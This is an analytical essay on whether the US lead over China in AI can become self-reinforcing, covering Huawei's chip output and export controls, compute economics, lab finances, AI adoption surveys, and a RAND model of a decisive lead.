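Chips are much harder for China to get. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, the estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's chips would provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

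The main bottleneck is memory. An AI processor sits idle unless memory can supply it with data fast enough, and the leading chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce this memory in quantity. Huawei has to use whatever memory it can find, as Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 show.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
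|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

American export controls are a large part of the reason. They restrict sales to China of high-bandwidth memory and the advanced lithography machines that print circuits on silicon. Without those machines, Huawei's chip manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimeter as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC. Epoch AI expects this disadvantage to last through 2030.

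Chinese companies found ways around the controls. In 2024, Huawei bought about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through a shell company. Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory in the months before the controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, so the controls may constrain these companies more from 2027 than they have so far.

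Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, mainly by putting more silicon into each package. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that Huawei presented a faster schedule in September. But Nvidia is improving too, and its advantage per chip should grow from about sevenfold now to about 17.5-fold in 2027. Huawei will still be three to four years behind, about the same as now.

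Connecting more chips helps make up for weak ones. Huawei's next system links 8,192, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, although communication between distant chips is slower. Software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. More recently, the Chinese company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If true, that would be technical progress, but China still doesn't have enough chips. Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad in September because it couldn't meet demand at home, according to Shilov (2026), *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

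Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's in 2028, even if China's production of memory wafers for AI chips grew 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project expects China may make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if the United States enforces its controls strictly. China's chip shortage could therefore decide who leads if transformative AI arrives this decade, but it may matter much less if transformative AI arrives later.

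Imports could close the gap sooner. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so three million would more than double the computing power China has received since 2022.

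The politics of these sales are unsettled. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spent years cultivating officials in Washington and Beijing to keep the company selling to China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) recounts that he resigned on November 12, 2026, amid a scandal. Anthropic wants tighter controls, which would also hold back its competitors.

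### How much of the gap comes from the loop?

The computing gap between the United States and China is not a self-reinforcing lead to the extent that it depends on export controls. American companies can buy Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, and Chinese companies mostly can't. If the United States loosened the controls, much of the gap could disappear even if neither side's AI earnings changed.

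American companies would still outspend Chinese ones, though. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute that year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI.

Compute also attracts talent. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang writes that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they will have more compute there. Nvidia benefits from its own feedback loop, because the leading AI companies push its chips to their limits and expose problems it can then fix. But export controls could start a similar loop in China by giving Chinese developers a reason to work with Huawei. Epoch AI thinks that this has barely begun and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get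 them.

### How much speed compute buys

Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast if the two labs' models were equally good. More compute lets a lab run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some of those researchers will duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

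If speed depends on a power of compute, these two numbers determine the exponent:

speed ratio = (compute ratio)^*a*

*a* = ln 1.9 ÷ ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

The exponent is about one half, so the speed ratio is roughly the square root of the compute ratio.

| Compute ratio | Speed ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 4 |
| 100 | 10 |

Doubling a lab's research compute makes it about 40 percent faster. Doubling its speed takes four times as much compute, and quadrupling it takes sixteen times as much. For the loop to keep going through research alone, a lab that is 40 percent faster would have to earn about twice as much. That could happen if most customers want the best model, but is less likely if many are satisfied with a slightly older one.

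The exponent may rise above one half. In Cotra's formula, research speed is the square root of the product of labor and experiment compute. If AI did all the research, extra chips would increase both, so 3.5 times the compute would make research 3.5 times as fast. Parrack also expects compute to become easier to convert into speed as AI improves. How much the exponent rises depends on whether experiments become the bottleneck.

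In a year, a lab that is 1.9 times as fast as its rival would do research that takes the rival almost 23 months, leaving the rival nearly 11 months further behind. Chinese companies have not fallen behind that quickly, so if Parrack's estimate is right, they must get almost half of their progress (0.9 out of 1.9) from copying, distillation and other ways of catching up. Better security at American labs could then widen the gap even if nobody bought more chips.

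Compute also limits how many customers a company can serve. RAND points out that training a frontier model takes only a fraction of a large developer's compute. This helps explain how a Chinese company can come close to the best models with far fewer chips, but running a model for hundreds of millions of people is harder with so few. Parrack calculates that the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China even if their models were equally good.

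### Does the loop pay for itself?

Anthropic's growth is the best evidence that an early lead reinforces itself. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was more than $11.5 billion, up from $787 million a year earlier, according to Fortune (2026). In the third quarter it was $17 billion. Sacra, an investment research company, reports from Anthropic's stock market listing filing that quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, when the company made an operating loss of $567 million, or 3 percent of revenue.

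Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter, but it was paying less for compute then. Its contract with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a discount in May and June 2026, according to Analytics Drift. At the full rate, the contract would equal 22 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

So Anthropic's income roughly covers its present costs. It is much less certain to cover future costs, because the filing also disclosed about $895 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. How long Anthropic would take to bring in that much revenue depends almost entirely on how fast it grows.

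| Revenue growth per quarter | Time to take in $895 billion |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 13 years |
| 10 percent | 4.6 years |
| 20 percent | 3.1 years |
| 47 percent | 1.9 years |

These times are too optimistic because some of the revenue must pay for staff and other costs. Still, the commitments look manageable if Anthropic keeps growing quickly, but ruinous if that growth stops.

OpenAI is further from covering its costs. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. The Next Web later reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI has signed computing deals that assume it will eventually earn hundreds of billions of dollars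 a year.

Most of the money for new data centers comes from sources other than AI revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on them in 2026. At their third-quarter rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $108 billion a year, or 16 percent of that. This comparison somewhat understates AI's contribution, because Google, Microsoft and others also earn money from AI and the data centers will last for years. But older businesses such as advertising, along with investors and lenders, fund much of the construction.

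Outside capital lets companies buy compute years before they have earned the money for it. This speeds up the loop but also makes it depend on what investors expect. If investors are right about future income, they are funding later rounds of the loop early. Otherwise, their money is a subsidy that can widen a lead for a time even when *k* is negative.

Outside funding weakens the connection between leading and investing, because a well-funded follower can buy compute before its own revenue can cover the bill. OpenAI earned less than Anthropic in the second and third quarters and lost far more, yet it can still pay for enormous amounts of compute.

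Chinese companies have more trouble raising money than American ones. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that China often subsidizes whole industries, which encourages competition but reduces profits. In January 2026, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla alone.

### What could break the loop

Chips lose their value quickly. New AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). At that pace, about half of the AI compute that chipmakers have ever sold was sold in the past nine months, so a company or country has to keep buying to stay ahead.

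Suppose the United States has nine times as much compute as China, and Chinese companies suddenly become able to buy as many new chips as American ones. If total capacity keeps doubling every nine months and we ignore other countries, the ratio falls to 2.3 to 1 after nine months and 1.5 to 1 after eighteen. The American advantage therefore depends much more on continued access to new chips than on the chips already installed.

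Falling prices would similarly help followers, who could buy the same computing power for less than the leader paid. They would also hurt data center owners. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data center brings in nearly $200 million a month at current prices. If the price of computing power halved, so would that income, but the owner would still owe the same amount on its loans. Developers that rent computing power would benefit unless they had signed long contracts at the old price. For now, computing power is expensive, and Anthropic mainly blamed costly short-term contracts for its third-quarter loss.

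A short hardware life would have a similar effect. Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000, or $6,700 a year if it stays useful for six years. If better chips make it uneconomic to run after three years, it costs $13,300 a year and must earn twice as much each year to cover its price.

The most sudden break would be a loss of funding. CSIS warns that capital can leave American AI companies as easily as it arrived, and that the wider economy now depends on it. Without investment in information processing equipment and software, American GDP would have grown by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. OpenAI would be more exposed than Google, which has large profits from other businesses. Suppliers such as Nvidia and Oracle depend on OpenAI's ability to pay.

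A funding crisis in the United States would not immediately give Chinese companies more compute, because they would still be short of chips. But if American customers cut their orders, Nvidia would have more chips to spare and a stronger reason to seek permission to sell them to China.

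## The spread of AI use in the American and Chinese economies

Better models and more chips make a country richer only if people use them. Jeffrey Ding expects the country that adopts AI most widely to gain most, as he argues happened with earlier general-purpose technologies. It is too early to test this against decades of growth, but we now have figures on how many people and firms use AI in the United States and China, and some early evidence on what they gain from it.

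### How many people use AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product. It uses the same method for both countries, adjusting usage data from its own software for differences in devices and internet access. The figures below for 2025 and early 2026 come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

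| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% | – |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

CSIS calculated from the earliest figures that about 58 million working-age Americans and 150 million working-age Chinese used AI. Applying the early 2026 figures to the same populations gives about 69 million and 160 million. The United States therefore added slightly more users than China, although China has more than four times as many people of working age.

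Official Chinese counts are far higher. In the six months to December 2025, 602 million people, or 42.8 percent of the population, used generative AI, according to China Innovation Watch. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) puts the share above 50 percent by the end of June 2026.

The December figure counts someone who tried a chatbot once in six months as a user. Microsoft's estimate, by contrast, probably misses many Chinese users. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the data have limited coverage in parts of China and leave out AI features built into other software. China's internet companies have been adding such features to their platforms (The Wire China, 2026).

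It is unclear whether China or the United States has the larger share of people using AI. China Innovation Watch compares China's 42.8 percent with a survey in which 54.6 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI, and concludes that China is behind. But the Chinese percentage includes children and retired people. If nine in ten of China's 602 million users were of working age, about 55 percent of its working-age population used AI, the same as in the United States.

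The share of people who use AI is also a poor guide to national power. The United Arab Emirates comes first in Microsoft's ranking, at 70.1 percent, and the United States is 21st.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI recently. The share that had used it in any business function rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six surveys at a time and found that the share among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 percent in February to 40.7 percent in October.

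China's industry ministry said in July that AI's "penetration rate" had passed 30 percent among major large and medium-sized enterprises, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). That is close to the American figure of 33.5 percent for firms with 100 to 249 employees, though the ministry may not be counting the same thing. Surveys of both countries have produced different results. CSIS cites one from 2024 in which 83 percent of Chinese organizations and 65 percent of American ones used generative AI, and another from 2025 in which North America and Greater China were practically tied.

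Results differ even more among surveys of the United States alone. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares several from late 2025.

| What the survey measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

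Surveys of AI use disagree largely because some count firms and others count workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers. If all of these firms used AI and no others did, a survey could correctly report an adoption rate of either 0.9 percent or 56 percent.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted the Census Bureau's answers by employment, the share rose only from 18 to 32 percent, still far below 78 percent. Allen suggests that firms answering the Census Bureau may think it is asking about substantial use, while executives in other surveys may feel pressure to say they use AI.

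Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10 percent of firms said yes. The share rose to about 18 percent when the bureau began asking about any business function. In October 2026 it replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, which may confuse some firms.

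Spending records avoid these problems, but they miss free tools and don't show how much anyone uses the paid ones. More than half of the businesses sampled by Ramp, which tracks corporate spending, paid for AI in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

### Use and productivity

Many people who use AI at work use it very little. In November 2025, 41 percent of American workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what someone got done in those hours, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4 percent.

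In the survey reported in NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three, or less than half a percent a year. But they answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so their answers predate most of the agents that businesses now use. Hours of use will also become a worse measure of AI use as agents spread, since an agent can work all night on a task that took its user five minutes to describe.

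The best evidence of a large effect comes from software. Microsoft reports that programmers worldwide uploaded code changes to GitHub, a code-sharing site, 78 percent more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The number of completed code contributions associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. These figures count code but don't measure its value, a weakness they share with Anthropic's figures for its own engineers. Still, American employment of software developers was only about 4 percent higher in March 2026 than a year earlier. If growth in code was similar in the United States, most of it came from more code per developer.

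For other sectors, there is more evidence about AI use than about its results. In late 2025, about 63 percent of American workers in finance and 62 percent in professional services (including law, accounting and engineering) used generative AI at work. Use was growing fastest in manufacturing. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) notes that at least 92 percent of firms in every sector except information, which includes software and publishing, reported no effect on employment. This is only indirect evidence about productivity, because the same staff could produce more without any change in employment.

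### AI Plus and the American plans

China's government published its "AI Plus" policy for using AI in six areas, including science, industry, consumer services and government, in August 2025. Its main target is for AI agents, intelligent devices and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It is hard to say what would count as meeting that target. If owning a phone with an AI assistant is enough, China could meet it without much change in how people work.

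The plan for factories has more specific goals. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, issued by China's industry ministry and other agencies, calls for 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical uses by 2027, according to a translation from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Provinces then set their own targets. Jiangsu plans to launch about 100 of the agents and carry out "AI + Manufacturing" diagnostics at every industrial firm above a certain size, according to the provincial government's *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for "Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing"* (2026). Agents and datasets are easy to count, but a factory could have both without producing more goods.

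The results so far are modest. Manufacturing's share of AI applications in China rose from 19.9 percent in 2024 to 25.9 percent in 2025, according to Sinolytics' *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*. That was still well below the shares for marketing and R&D, and Sinolytics concludes that the most valuable industrial uses have yet to reach scale.

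The closest American equivalent is the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It proposes places where companies can test AI under looser rules and studies of how much AI raises productivity in fields such as health care and agriculture. The White House also told federal agencies in April 2025 to remove barriers to their own use of AI. The United States has no national adoption target like China's and leaves most decisions about adoption to businesses.

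### Does China still have an implementation gap?

Ding (November 2024) argued in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that China was much better at developing AI than at spreading it through the economy. Most of his evidence concerned earlier digital technologies. In 2018, more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. In 2020, fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized enterprises had begun using data-based predictions to improve their business. Ding also cited Chinese censorship rules that are difficult to apply to chatbots, and a pool of AI practitioners less than half the size of America's.

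Microsoft's estimates support him, since they show that AI use in China hardly grew in early 2026 even though Chinese models were very good by then. The Wire China attributes this to weak demand rather than a lack of good models. At the Lunar New Year in February, Chinese internet companies offered people cash to try their AI products.

The official counts of users support the opposite conclusion. So does Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026), which reports that 89.6 percent of major industrial firms had made digital upgrades by December 2025. But that figure does not cover the smaller firms that worried Ding, and a digital upgrade may involve no AI.

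China has a clear lead in industrial robots. In 2024 its factories had more than 2 million, five times as many as America's, though China also has far more factory workers. This lead may not help much with AI for office work, where cloud computing is more useful and CSIS still considers Chinese adoption relatively low.

Ding's gap has probably narrowed among large Chinese companies and may have disappeared among consumers, but there is little reason to think it has closed among small firms.

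China's shortage of chips could also limit adoption. Answering 700 million people's occasional questions takes far less computing power than running agents all day for a large part of the workforce. If agents bring most of the economic gains, adoption will be easier for the country with more chips, and so will depend partly on the compute loop.

### Why adoption may be slow, and why it may matter most

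*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between improving AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Methods can improve in months, but adoption takes longer because companies have to change jobs, procedures and habits, and because mistakes are dangerous in fields like medicine. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked good in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave many false alarms.

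If they are right, a few months' lead in models would hardly affect economic growth. A company that takes five years to reorganize around AI will have better models available when it finishes, whichever developer was ahead when it started.

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also argued that adoption is important, but they started from nearly the opposite expectation, that AI will transform the economy, mainly by doing ordinary work in every industry. They attributed only about a fifth of the growth in American labor productivity since 1988 to spending on research and development, and about half to more equipment and other capital for workers. They also argued that AI able to do everything a researcher does, including physical experiments and working with colleagues, could do most other jobs, so research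 would not be automated long before everything else.

AI may spread faster in AI research than in other work, because AI research happens almost entirely on computers and the people doing it know the technology best. Anthropic says Claude led about a quarter of its AI research work by August 2026. Only months earlier, nine in ten executives had seen no effect on productivity at their own firms.

Erdil and Barnett could still be right about where most of the value will come from, but that wouldn't tell us who will get it. Research might add little to GDP directly yet determine which company has the best models to sell to everyone else.

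The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that companies may have to reorganize less to use agents than they did to use earlier technologies. Factory owners had to rearrange their buildings to benefit from electric motors, but an agent can use the email, spreadsheets and websites that a company's employees already use. Manufacturing Business Technology's *The Rapid Embrace of AI in China* describes people setting up an agent called OpenClaw on their laptops. One of them, a human resources manager, hoped it would find and screen résumés across several recruitment platforms, which would not have to be rebuilt for this.

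The growth of agents in programming supports this reply, but programming is an unusually easy case. Programmers already had tests for checking code and could easily undo a bad change, whereas a hospital can't undo a wrong dose. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but someone must still decide what an agent may do without permission and who is liable for its mistakes.

AI use in health care is already higher than one might expect. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1 percent in November 2025 to 27.6 percent in early October 2026, above the average for all firms. But a clinic that uses AI only to write letters counts the same in the survey as one that uses it for diagnosis, so much of this use may be for tasks where errors do little harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

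### Where the best model matters

Suppose the leading country uses AI for 20 percent of its work and saves half the time on it, while a follower with weaker models uses AI for 30 percent and saves 40 percent of the time. The follower then saves 12 percent of its total working time and the leader only 10 percent. Better models matter most when they can do tasks that weaker ones can't. If they let the leader use AI for 30 percent of its work too, it saves 15 percent of its total working time.

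Jason Furman, who compares AI models to ever faster cars, likens people in cybersecurity, espionage and some cutting-edge research to racing drivers, the few who do need the top speed. He told Sweet that for national security, the second-best model "just may not work".

In cybersecurity, a model's usefulness depends on how good it is compared with the opponent's. A bank could use an excellent model to find and fix nearly all the flaws in its software and still lose money if an attacker's better model found one that the bank had missed. Research can be similar if the first company to find a drug gets the patent. An accountant, by contrast, needs a model that gets the accounts right, and a rival's better model doesn't make those accounts less correct. Airbnb uses an open-weight model from Alibaba, a Chinese company, for customer service.

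Furman's comparison works less well for long tasks, because small differences in reliability add up. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 100 steps without an error 37 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, that falls to 13 percent. Good agents correct some of their errors, which reduces the difference, but a seemingly small advantage can still determine whether a company can trust a model with a whole project.

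Businesses also seem willing to pay for better models. In Ramp's data, Anthropic's share of paying businesses rose sharply in early 2026 and overtook OpenAI's, even though much cheaper open-weight models were available. Businesses may become less willing to pay more if every model can eventually do most tasks easily.

### Using the leader's models

A follower country can gain a lot from AI developed elsewhere. If a German manufacturer pays an American company $1 million a year for AI that saves it $5 million, $4 million of the gain stays in Germany, at least until competition forces the manufacturer to pass some of it on to customers abroad. Companies in the leading country can gain from followers' models in the same way, as Airbnb does.

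The leader could reduce these gains by restricting access to its models. OpenAI and Anthropic already don't offer their models in China, but Chinese businesses can use domestic ones that are several months behind. The restriction's effect therefore depends on how much that lag matters, which is little for customer service and possibly a lot for cybersecurity. A wider restriction would also reduce American developers' income and give other countries a reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models, which no government can withdraw once people have downloaded them.

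Followers would face a more serious problem if leading companies kept their best models internal, because they couldn't adopt those models or train their own on the outputs. A company with a much better internal model could also use it to design drugs or write software and sell those instead, keeping gains that would otherwise have gone to its customers. But it would give up income from selling the model and have to learn businesses it knows little about. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling access to pay for their chips. If that changed, even a country that was excellent at adopting AI could be left with second-best models.

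## RAND's model of when a lead becomes permanent

Data, automated research, chips and adoption all affect one another, so studying each alone can't show whether a lead will last. Sytsma combines them in a model of two economies, a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a group of allies. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if feedback keeps widening the income gap and no policy the follower could feasibly adopt would restore the balance. By this definition, even a small lead can be decisive if it reinforces itself, while a large lead that is shrinking is not.

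### Three linked gaps

The model follows the leader's advantage in three things. The technology gap, Δx, is how much more productive the leader's methods make each worker, human or AI. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more the leader has enlarged its workforce by using AI. The hardware gap, Δh, is how much more capacity it has to run AI. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Three equations describe how the gaps change:

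yearly change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

yearly change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (any excess of Δz over Δh)

yearly change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
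| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use of AI improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

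Each λ works like *k* in the single equation for a lead, so a gap with a negative λ shrinks unless another term sustains it.

The leader can't keep widening its lead in deployment without machines to run the extra AI. When Δz exceeds Δh, hardware "binds", meaning that it slows deployment, and the leader learns only from the AI it runs. If investment responds quickly to higher productivity, the income gap, Δy, equals Δx + Δz while hardware is ample and Δx + Δh when it binds.

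### Three ways for a lead to grow

Once the head start ends, φ, ξ and ψ fade to zero, and the other terms determine whether the gaps shrink or grow. Sytsma finds three ways the gaps can grow.

If λx is above zero, better technology directly speeds up its own improvement, as in the research loop. The lead then grows regardless of the other values.

If λx is negative, a lead can still grow through what Sytsma calls the deployment flywheel, which is a broad version of the data loop. Better technology leads to wider use (ρ), and wider use improves the technology (β). With ample hardware, the gap widens if

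βρ > λx × λz

The left side is the strength of the loop. The right side combines the rates at which leads in technology and deployment fade, and it is positive because both rates are negative.

When hardware binds, the leader can still pull ahead by reinvesting, as in the compute loop. Higher income buys hardware (μ), which allows more deployment, which improves the technology (β). The gap widens if

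βμ > λx × (λh + μ)

A hardware lead fades at the rate λh, but the income it brings in replaces part of what is lost, so μ also appears on the right here.

Sytsma illustrates the model with a "stable gap" example, in which every λ is −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With ample hardware, the gap widens because βρ, at 0.08, exceeds λx × λz, at 0.0225. The equations imply that the log gaps would eventually grow by about 13 percent a year, doubling about every five years.

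When hardware binds, βμ is 0.010 and λx × (λh + μ) is 0.015, so the gap shrinks. In the long run it shrinks by only about 2 percent a year, slowly enough to look stable over two decades. Sytsma starts the leader equally far ahead in all three things. Deployment then grows faster than hardware, so hardware binds almost immediately and keeps the gap from widening indefinitely.

This result is quite fragile. The gap would widen even with hardware binding if β were just above 0.3 instead of 0.2, or if μ were 0.065 instead of 0.05, and nobody can measure either parameter precisely enough to tell these values apart.

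In the model, hardware becomes the limiting factor when the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware, whether both sides have many chips or few. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so hardware wouldn't become the limiting factor until the US advantage in deployment was also about 9 to 1. A large hardware lead therefore lets the deployment flywheel widen the leader's advantage further before hardware limits it.

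In this model, a country with worse technology can overtake its rival by using AI more intensively. With the stable-gap values and ample hardware, a country whose rival's technology is 1.65 times as good eventually takes the lead in technology if its advantage in deployment is more than about 2 to 1. This is close to Jeffrey Ding's view that adoption matters most, although in the model adoption gives a country the lead only because use improves the technology. Sytsma similarly points out that DeepSeek's success with R1 narrowed the gap in models but not in deployment or infrastructure, and that China might gain an advantage through large-scale deployment.

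### The 4,000 simulations

Since most of these values are unknown, Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table. He ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. The head start was 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded quickly in half the runs and slowly in the rest.

| Head start and investment | Gap closes | Gap widens, but less than 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
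|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months, fast | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months, slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months, fast | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| All runs | 21% | 28% | 51% |

A longer head start barely changed how often the gap closed, but when the gap widened, a longer head start made it much larger by year 20. Slow investment mostly delayed the extreme outcomes.

A leader that starts level with the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to be 100 times richer after 20 years. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire income for ten years to match one year of that spending. Lowering the cutoff from 100-fold to 50-fold adds only about one percentage point to the share of model runs that reach it.

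Of the 2,024 runs that reached 100-fold, 1,942 (96 percent) had a positive λx. Of the rest, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and 2 on the deployment flywheel. Runs with self-reinforcing technology took a median of about 10 years to get there, and some took only three, compared with a median of 14.5 years for runs without it.

The way Sytsma sorted the runs makes self-reinforcing technology look more dominant than it may be. He credited it with every run in which λx was even slightly above zero, even if the other loops contributed a lot. He sorted the remaining runs by what was driving them when they crossed the threshold, so many that began with the deployment flywheel but ran short of hardware on the way counted as reinvestment.

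### Why half the runs is not a 50 percent chance

Sytsma says that the simulations are not forecasts. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in 62.5 percent of the runs. A positive λx means that technology reinforces itself, and in this model it always widens the gap. The choice of range therefore determined that the lead would grow in those runs.

About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and 78 percent of that number reached 100-fold, compared with 5 percent of the other 1,500 or so. A reader who accepts Sytsma's other ranges can therefore substitute a different probability that λx is positive.

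| Probability that λx is positive | Share of runs reaching 100-fold |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation based on Eth and Davidson's work on automated AI research. Software progress has recently been doubling the effective computing power of AI about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma supposed that full automation would make this four times as fast. He assumed that half of software progress counts toward his broader measure of technology, and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader after rivals have copied the rest. This gives

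0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

which he rounded down to 0.5.

Using this number for λx is a problem because the calculation gives the amount by which the leader pulls away each year, but the model multiplies λx by the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader is 2.7 times ahead. If the leader is 1.3 times ahead, it pulls away about a quarter as fast in the model as in the calculation, and if it is 100 times ahead, nearly five times as fast. A steady advantage in research speed belongs in φ, which would widen the lead without making it accelerate.

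The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated AI research, though followers such as MiniMax are already automating theirs. The model keeps λx constant for 20 years. In Gan's model, by contrast, each side's research speeds up as its own AI improves, and the follower gets the same boost when it reaches the same capability.

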